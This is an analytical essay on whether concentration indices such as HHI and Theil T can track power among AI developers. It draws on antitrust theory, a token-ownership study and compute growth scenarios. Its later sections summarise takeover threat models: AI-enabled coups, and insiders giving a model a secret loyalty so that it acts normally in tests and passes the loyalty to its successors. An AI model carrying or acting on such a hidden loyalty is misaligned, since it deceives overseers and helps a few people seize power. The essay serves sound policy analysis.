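In 1967 Michael Finkelstein and Richard Friedberg proposed an entropy measure of industrial concentration for use in antitrust. The economist George Stigler replied in a published comment that the HHI had a theoretical connection to competition and entropy did not. Entropy still became popular with researchers, and by 1975, according to *Asymmetry, Entropy, and Policy*, all the European Economic Community's studies of concentration used it, but US merger guidelines adopted the HHI.

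The connection Stigler had in mind is easiest to see in a model of competition named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to sell and assumes that its rivals will not change their output. Selling one more unit earns the market price but slightly lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. A large firm loses more in this way than a small one, so it holds back more. Hause (1977), in *The Measurement of Concentrated Industrial Structure and the Size Distribution of Firms*, sets out the result. When no firm wants to change its output,

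(p − c) ÷ p = s ÷ e

where p is the price, c is the firm's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), s is its share and e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises 1%. The left-hand side is the firm's profit margin on its last unit. To get the industry's average margin, weight each firm's margin by its share and add them up:

Σ s × (s ÷ e) = HHI ÷ e

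with the HHI as a fraction. The next table shows the average margins this formula gives for four markets when e is 2.

| Firms | HHI | Average margin | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 50% each | 5,000 | 25.0% | 0 |
| Five with 20% each | 2,000 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Five with 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% | 2,250 | 11.3% | 0.065 |
| The same five plus ten with 0.5% each | 2,033 | 10.2% | 0.927 |

Stigler's objection rules out using T as a guide to margins. T is zero in both of the first two markets, although margins are two and a half times as high in the first as in the second. T is by far the highest in the last market, where margins are close to the lowest.

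The objection is much weaker against exp(H). Ahern and colleagues note that when firms are identical, the average margin in Cournot's model depends only on the number of firms, which every effective number gives correctly. For the five unequal firms in the table, replacing the HHI with 1 ÷ exp(H) lowers the predicted margin only from 11.3% to 10.7%. Ahern and colleagues also cite work from 1980 showing that other models of competition connect margins to other measures in the same family. The HHI's advantage therefore depends on assuming that firms compete as Cournot described.

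### Efficient firms also grow large

In the 1970s the economist Harold Demsetz challenged the usual explanation for high profits in concentrated industries. He argued that the profits may come from the leading firms' efficiency, since firms with low costs tend to win customers and grow. Hause points out that in Cournot's own model, too, the firms with the lowest marginal costs end up with the largest shares.

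Suppose two firms each have a marginal cost of $1 and the elasticity of demand is 1. Cournot's model gives a price of $2, and each firm has half the market. One firm then halves its cost. The price falls to $1.50 and that firm's share rises to 67%. The HHI goes from 5,000 to 5,556 and T from 0 to 0.057, and the average margin rises from 50% to 56%. Both indices correctly indicate higher margins, but customers pay 25% less, so an alarm based on either index would have gone off because of a change that helped customers.

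Looking at prices as well as shares would help distinguish a more efficient leader from one exploiting its position, but it would not resolve concerns about power. A developer that reached a 67% share by being better and cheaper would still have whatever influence that share brought, and antitrust evidence about prices has little bearing on how the developer would use that influence.

Hause quotes a 1971 review by the economist Leonard Weiss of some 32 early studies, which typically found a positive relation between concentration and profits that was statistically significant but fairly weak. Stigler's own data suggested no relation when the HHI was below 2,500.

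If a concentration index were related to outcomes only above some threshold, it would work well as an alarm, because values below the threshold could be ignored. Hause doubted that such a threshold existed. He saw little theoretical reason to expect one, and many researchers had divided industries into just two groups, concentrated and unconcentrated, which can make a gradual effect look sudden.

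The choice of index also matters most in highly concentrated industries, where an alarm would be most relevant. Across 91 US industries, the HHI and the combined share of the top four firms had a correlation of 0.936, and many economists concluded that it hardly mattered which one they used. When Hause kept only the industries where the top four had a combined share above 70%, the correlation dropped to 0.705. Among Swedish industries with an HHI above 1,600, it was 0.614. The five-developer compute panels in the previous sections all have an HHI above 1,600.

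Later work has further weakened the theoretical case for the HHI. Ahern and colleagues observe that, as profitability rises, the index rises under some reasonable assumptions and falls under others.

Hause's analysis also identifies two things that shares leave out. Cournot's firms act independently, so a group that colluded would have higher margins than its HHI implies. Hause therefore treats the HHI as a lower limit for a sensible measure. The other omission is the ability of small firms to expand. If small firms supply a fraction v of the market and increase their output by f percent for each 1% rise in price, the average margin becomes

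HHI ÷ (e + fv)

With an HHI of 2,250, a demand elasticity of 2 and small firms supplying a fifth of the market, the margin is 11.3% if the small firms cannot expand and 7.5% if their supply elasticity, f, is 5. In AI, the small firms might be companies that run open-weight models for customers. Their market shares would not show how quickly they could serve customers leaving a dominant developer.

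### The same ledger with different results

Contradictions like these can arise even when no data are missing, as a study of cryptocurrency shows. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin measured who held two tokens, LINK and UNI, over the same 90 days in 2026. Every transfer of both tokens is public. LINK belongs to Chainlink, a service that supplies data to other programs, and UNI gives its holders votes over the trading system Uniswap.

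The HHI for UNI ranged from 109 to 2,336, depending on which holders were counted, which types of address were excluded, how long a period was used for transfers, and whether addresses belonging to one owner were combined. Liu and colleagues consider every version defensible. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the lowest figure would count as unconcentrated and the highest would fall well within the highly concentrated range.

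Some of the choices are about whether to count tokens that no ordinary investor holds. Uniswap itself held 28% of UNI, and another 10.8% was at a "burn" address, where nobody can retrieve it. With such tokens included, UNI's HHI was 872 and LINK's was 135. Without the burned tokens and those held by the issuers, the figures were 109 and 115, so UNI went from six times as concentrated as LINK to slightly less concentrated. The same question applies to chips, since nearly a third of those Google owned at the end of 2025 were not yet running.

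The Gini coefficient for UNI moved by less than 0.003 across the same range of choices. At 0.998 it was already so close to its maximum that it had almost no room to rise, so this stability doesn't show that it is reliable. Liu and colleagues also left out addresses with a zero balance, reasoning that they would add nothing to either index. That is correct for the HHI but not for the Gini coefficient or T. UNI had 386,029 addresses with a positive balance, and adding the same number of empty ones would raise T by ln 2, or 0.69.

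Liu and colleagues' results depended as much on which shares they measured as on how they counted the holders. Ownership of both tokens was extremely unequal, but transfers were not concentrated, with average weekly HHIs of 421 for LINK and 386 for UNI. An address's balance had almost no correlation with how many others it dealt with. Two addresses together had enough votes to reach a quorum on changes to UNI's rules, while only five of the fifty largest senders held enough tokens to open a proposal. Someone who measured only transfers would have called the system competitive and missed the two holders who could change how it worked.

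The index also stayed stable while the largest senders changed. The fifty largest senders of UNI consistently handled about 77% of the weekly flow, but on average only 63% of them were still in the top fifty a week later. Power depends greatly on whether one firm keeps a dominant position or the position passes between firms.

A draft of the study reported that the wealthiest addresses and the best connected ones formed separate groups. This result came from an error in one line of code, which made repeated transfers between the same two addresses overwrite one another instead of adding up. The error discarded about 85% of the volume among the most active addresses. When Liu and colleagues corrected it, the separation between the groups disappeared.

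They recommend publishing a range of values with the choices behind each one. For AI compute, the range would run from 325 points for the five developers' shares of the world total to 4,948 for the chips that they or their parent companies own. That is a factor of 15, compared with 21 for UNI.

### Testing an index of AI developers

The great-power studies had panels about as small as the AI one, and even 150 years of data did not settle what their index predicted. Epoch AI's compute estimates provide two annual readings. A quarterly series that began in 2026 would have twenty by the end of 2030, but successive quarters resemble each other. If the index and the outcome each had a correlation of 0.8 with their own value in the previous quarter, the twenty readings would contain only about as much information as four independent ones. A correlation between the index and the outcome would then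 have to be around 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The outcome is also hard to measure. Wars have dates and economists can estimate profit margins, but no one keeps a record of when AI developers have imposed their decisions on others, so researchers have nothing yet to compare an index with. They could start such a record with narrower events that can be dated, such as a sudden price increase, a rival losing access to a model, or a government dropping a rule after a developer objected.

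Choosing an index by its past performance would be risky with so little data. Wayman compared eight published indicators of how far alliances had formed blocs and found that some moved in opposite directions. If eight indicators were useless and independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test. Wayman guarded against this by circulating his hypotheses to colleagues before he analyzed the data. The publisher of an AI index could do the same by announcing the panel, the formula and the threshold before the first reading.

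The link between the HHI and margins carries over less well to AI. Hause's version of Cournot's model assumes a single product with a single price, while the price per token of different AI models varies more than tenfold. Hause also warns that if shares fluctuate rapidly and more or less at random, there is little reason to expect an index of them to predict anything economists care about. OpenAI's share of its and Anthropic's combined revenue fell from about 70% to about 38% in eight months. That change was hardly random, but a market where shares move that fast is very different from the settled one the theory describes.

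For these reasons, neither the 1,800 threshold from merger review nor any threshold for T has an established meaning for AI developers. An agency could still use a threshold to decide when to look more closely. A false alarm would do little harm if the agency only asked developers for internal figures, but breaking up a company or restricting its access to chips would require evidence that no index of shares can yet provide.

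## Whether developers' shares track power

Concentration indices have predicted war and profits poorly, but they might work better for AI. Compute, revenue and capability each help a developer get more of the other two, so a growing share could be both a cause and a sign of a lasting lead. If so, an index could be used to detect the lead years before it gave the developer power over anyone.

### How a lead could feed itself

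In what You and Bye call the "compute feedback loop", revenue pays for compute, compute helps produce better models, and better models bring in more revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and in 2025 their compute also grew faster than the world total. The loop can also hold back smaller rivals. The hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers these two companies the most likely cause. Developers with less revenue would find the higher price harder to pay.

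Growth alone does not concentrate compute. If two developers have 60% and 40% of the compute and each triples its own, their shares stay the same. The leader's share rises only if being larger makes a developer grow faster.

Suppose each developer's compute next year is proportional to its compute this year raised to a power b. If the leader now has r times as much compute as its rival, it will have r^b times as much in a year and r^(b^t) times as much after t years. With shares of 60% and 40%, r is 1.5. If b is 1, the shares never change. If b is 1.2, the leader's share rises to 73% after five years and the Theil index T rises from 0.020 to 0.113. If b is 0.8, the leader's share falls to 53% after five years.

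The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on b being above 1, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its revenue passed OpenAI's in 2026, so OpenAI's larger size did not protect its lead. But the two companies together outgrew the rest of the industry, so the loop may be moving compute toward a small leading group whose order keeps changing.

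Automated research could push b higher. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the first developer to automate AI research might pull so far ahead that its competitors could not catch up. More chips would let a developer run more AI researchers, so its share of compute would matter more than it does now, when research depends on people who are scarce and can change employers.

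### Five years of faster growth

In Epoch AI's May 2026 scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so their combined share grows by a third each year. It starts at 20%, doubles in about two and a half years, and reaches about 80% within five.

Suppose the panel consists of ten holders who start with 10% each. Two then follow Epoch AI's scenario, and the other eight split the remainder equally. The table gives the resulting index values.

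| Time | Top two's share | T | HHI | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 year | 27% | 0.013 | 1,028 | 9.9 |
| 2 years | 36% | 0.065 | 1,151 | 9.4 |
| 2.4 years | 40% | 0.105 | 1,250 | 9.0 |
| 4 years | 63% | 0.442 | 2,167 | 6.4 |
| 4.8 years | 80% | 0.832 | 3,250 | 4.4 |

T rises throughout, but only about an eighth of the increase comes in the first half of the period. With errors like those in the five developers' compute estimates, T has to change by 0.04 to 0.08 before a reader can be confident that the change is real, so the rise during the first year would be too small to detect. T would have risen by 0.04 after about 20 months, when the top two had 32%, and by 0.08 after about 26 months, when they had 37%. Epoch AI published tentative estimates for the end of 2025 nearly five months later, in May 2026. With a similar delay, the warning would still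 come more than two years before the top two reached 80%. That might be enough time to pass a law, though probably not to build a competing supply of chips.

Anyone who expected this scenario would do better to watch the pair's combined share, which would give an earlier warning than T. Given Epoch AI's error ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic, and assuming the world total is known, an increase in the combined share would be detectable after roughly 7 to 16 months. T would take longer because it barely responds to changes when shares are nearly equal.

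Epoch AI calls its scenario naive, and the growth might stop for several reasons. Long-term contracts already cover much of the world's compute, so the two companies would have to buy out other users. Once they had most of the supply, they could grow only as fast as chipmakers and builders added to it. Continuing to quadruple would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

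### Routes that shares would miss

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs identify three components of extreme power concentration: an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can reverse it. Developers' shares are relevant mainly to the first component, acquiring power.

The components can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a growing lead raises the chance that a developer acquires such power from 20% to 40%, while new laws cut the chance that it could then disempower people from 50% to 20%. The chance of both falls from 10% to 8%, even though the index has risen.

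The next table lists several routes to power and shows whether T for the compute developers use would rise under each, assuming the panel stays fixed.

| Route | Would T rise? | What might reveal it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| One or two developers steadily outgrow the rest | Before they gain power | Their combined share |
| A government directs several developers | Not at first, but later if it merges them | Who can give the developers orders |
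| Developers act together | Not at all | Their agreements and terms of access |
| Developers share investors | Not at all | Voting rights and board seats |
| A chip or cloud supplier uses its position | During it, if supply moves between developers | Suppliers' shares and contracts |
| A few people take control of one company | Not at all | Checks inside the company |
| One developer gains a fast software lead | Not at all while compute is constant | Results from unreleased models |
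| People gradually lose influence to AI | Not necessarily at any stage | AI's part in the economy and government |

80,000 Hours illustrates the government route with an invented scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government, afraid of losing to China, places all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. The president then considers blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the compute behind US AI, but the council's economic models predict disaster and the idea of blocking it is dropped.

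An index of developers' shares would stay flat when the council took charge, because the companies would still be separate. It would jump only with the merger three years later, by which time the president could no longer stop it. A government might also gain this kind of power in other ways, such as by training military AI systems to obey one official instead of the law. That official might have no connection to any developer in the panel.

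According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, there is currently no stable balance between AI companies and the US government. The paper cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026. Shares of compute cannot show which side would prevail in such a dispute, because the government is not a competitor with a share of its own.

Developers could also act together without merging. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant imagined the three largest AI companies collecting a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. Each company's share could stay the same throughout. Another participant cited the ten largest companies' combined weight in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as fairly conclusive evidence of centralization. That figure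 measures the companies' market value and doesn't show whether they compete or cooperate.

Shared investors raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic and develop their own models. A shareholder in two competitors may have less reason to want them to undercut each other, even if it controls neither.

Suppliers may have more leverage than any developer. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026 and that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of AI compute, though Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025 imply about 55%. A supplier that favored one developer would eventually change the index, but threatening to do so might win concessions without changing how chips are allocated.

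### Control within one company

The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is one of the main accounts of deliberate seizures of power. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models help users shift power, says the report describes how a small group could use AI to take power. The group might be only a few of a developer's executives.

Stead and Hobbs point out that loyal AI systems might let a leader do without the generals, officials, board members and executives who can now remove that leader. This could happen without any change in the developer's compute or revenue.

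80,000 Hours describes a more covert version in which insiders give a model a secret loyalty to themselves. The model behaves normally in tests but helps train its successors to have the same loyalty, until some of them are working in government or the military. Outsiders would find this hardest to detect if one company's AI was much more sophisticated than everyone else's, because competitors with equally good models might be able to expose the loyalty. A large capability lead would therefore be evidence that the danger had grown, but not that anyone was exploiting it.

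### A software lead with the same chips

A developer could also pull ahead by finding better ways to use its existing chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could accelerate its own progress. In the software loop, AI designs better AI software, which designs still better software. The other two loops improve chip technology and increase chip production, so their effects could appear in compute figures, but the software loop could run while every developer's compute stayed the same.

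How far it could go depends on whether compute or research labor limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this with a standard economic formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of AI research labor, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. The lower ρ is, the harder replacement becomes.

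Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 10 times as fast.

The formula also implies that, with unlimited research labor, a developer with twice the compute would have a ceiling twice as high, so compute shares would indicate who could advance fastest. But the ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 1,024 if ρ is −0.1, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero. If labor can replace compute that easily, a developer with an ordinary share of compute could open an enormous lead, and T for compute would not change before or while it did so. Revenue shares might change later, but only if the developer chose to sell what it had built.

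### Losing influence without a dominant company

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if nobody tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, labor receives about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

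AI could gradually remove that dependence. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. As wages shrank, consumers would have less influence over what the economy produced. States funded by AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens, as in some oil states today. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed the process.

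No developer needs a large share for any of this to happen. Ten developers with equal shares could supply the AI, and T would stay at zero throughout. Competition between them could speed the process by making AI cheaper. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that competition might shift profits from AI developers to chipmakers or other businesses, but the money would still go to owners of capital instead of workers.

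T does not capture this, partly because it does not depend on the developers' total income. Two developers with shares of 80% and 20% have a T of 0.193 however much they earn. The larger one would receive 0.08% of the world's income if the two together earned a thousandth of it, and 40% if they earned half.

OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 was about a thousandth of the world economy, which is close to the first case. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, though they do not consider this a reasonable forecast. 80,000 Hours notes that no company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Publishing the leading developer's revenue as a fraction of the world economy would show its scale, which the index does not measure.

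Kulveit and colleagues propose different measures for gradual disempowerment. They would track AI's share of economic output separately from labor and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would follow the use of AI in courts, lawmaking and security forces, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures track the harm more directly, but they are not ready to use. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that replaces them, and where the critical thresholds are.

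Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops all make the problem worse, but people who felt threatened would organize and could slow, redirect or reverse the adoption of AI. This is a fair criticism of any account in which disempowerment proceeds smoothly. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that pressure in each part of society would weaken defenses in the others. Neither side estimates how strong the resistance would be.

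Jedlička also recalls the idea from economic sociology that descriptions of an economy, including indices, can change the behavior they describe. For example, customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A rising index of AI concentration might prompt regulators to act, but it might also persuade governments and companies that they had to seize the lead before someone else did. 80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to power concentration could trigger such a scramble.

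### Counting by who is in control

A defender of the index could answer several of these objections by grouping holdings according to who controls them. If one council could direct all five leading developers, they would count as a single holder. The HHI for their compute would rise from 2,219 to 10,000, and the effective number of developers would fall from 4.7 to 1. T would also rise, but only if the panel kept the other four places, with shares of zero.

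Partial control is harder to count. Merging two developers with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab, so an analyst could add a fraction of that amount for a partial link. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had 25.8% and 19.4% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, so treating them as one would add about 1,000 points. An analyst who counted Google's stake in Anthropic as a tenth of full control would add about 100. The weight is a matter of judgment, but publishing it would let others try a different one.

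Governments are the most difficult case. All five developers are American, so the US government has legal authority over each of them, but nobody would count them as one holder today. A practical test of control is whether an outside body can start or stop a developer's training runs, or decide who gets its models, without the developer's consent. An emergency law could suddenly give the government this control. Under this test, the index would rise when the government acquired control, which is earlier than the merger in the 80,000 Hours scenario, but it would still give no advance warning.

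Grouping developers by who controls them would not reveal secret agreements or models with hidden loyalties, since the analyst can account only for control that someone has disclosed or discovered.

### Adding suppliers and checks

Measuring several layers of the supply chain would fill some of the remaining gaps. Nvidia's 83% share alone puts the HHI for AI chips at at least 6,889, compared with 2,219 for the five developers' compute. Each layer needs its own figure because a customer who depends on a single chipmaker gains little from a choice of five developers, and an average across the layers would hide that dependence. Open-weight models do not remove it, since companies that run them for many customers still need chips and data centers.

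However, a high level of concentration is a poor warning sign, because an alarm that went off whenever one company had more than half of a layer would already be on for chips and would never turn off. Suppliers' exclusive agreements, refusals to sell and changes to contracts would probably be more useful signals than the HHI.

The third addition is a measure of the checks on powerful actors. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that concentrated power is most harmful when people cannot understand a decision, have it reviewed, negotiate its terms or change providers. A competing product is little help to a worker whose employer has already chosen another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that an account of how catastrophe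 could happen must explain why the available means of correction would fail.

An annual survey could fairly easily record some checks on developers, such as how many large customers could move to another developer within a month, whether independent auditors can inspect unreleased models, and how many people must approve a major change to a model's instructions. PowerBench tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether their responses depend on the user's nationality, the language of the request or whom it would affect. A model that refused such requests from the public might still obey its own developer, so the test would need to cover internal versions too.

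These measures should be reported separately from the index. A 10% increase in the leader's compute and the loss of an independent auditor have no common unit, so someone who combined them could make the total rise or fall by changing the weights. Checks have to apply to governments as well as companies. As 80,000 Hours points out, stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

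### When a falling index is bad news

Even a perfect measure of power concentration would not show whether less concentration was better. A sole developer would have no competitors, and so less reason to cut back on safety work. If dangerous capabilities were in one place, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts that power concentration could reduce these risks, and that if one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. But it adds that the struggle to become the sole developer or dominant country could make everyone more reckless.

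The risk of misuse depends more on the number of developers with dangerous models than on their shares. Suppose each one has a 2% chance per year, independently of the others, of letting such a model reach someone who would misuse it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 2% with one developer, 10% with five and 26% with fifteen. Neither T nor the HHI tracks this risk, but a count of these developers would. Even the count would be inadequate once one of them released its model for anyone to download.

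Racing depends largely on how close developers are in capability. A leader that is six months ahead can spend an extra two months on safety tests and still release first, but a leader that is one week ahead cannot. Nearly equal capability can therefore put more pressure on developers to shorten safety tests, even though it leaves customers and governments with good alternatives.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs these effects for a proposal to combine Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). A single project would end racing between Western developers, but China might respond by speeding up. The project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and perhaps more resources to protect them, but it might attract more serious attacks. The rest of the world would have less access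 to advanced AI, and the project would be more closely tied to the US government.

Forethought considers the overall effect of centralizing AI development in a single project very unclear, but tentatively concludes that it would be bad because it would increase the risk from concentrated power. It recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges instead of making a single project more likely. If developers merged into one project, a Theil index that grouped shares by control would rise steeply whether the project had strict outside oversight or none.
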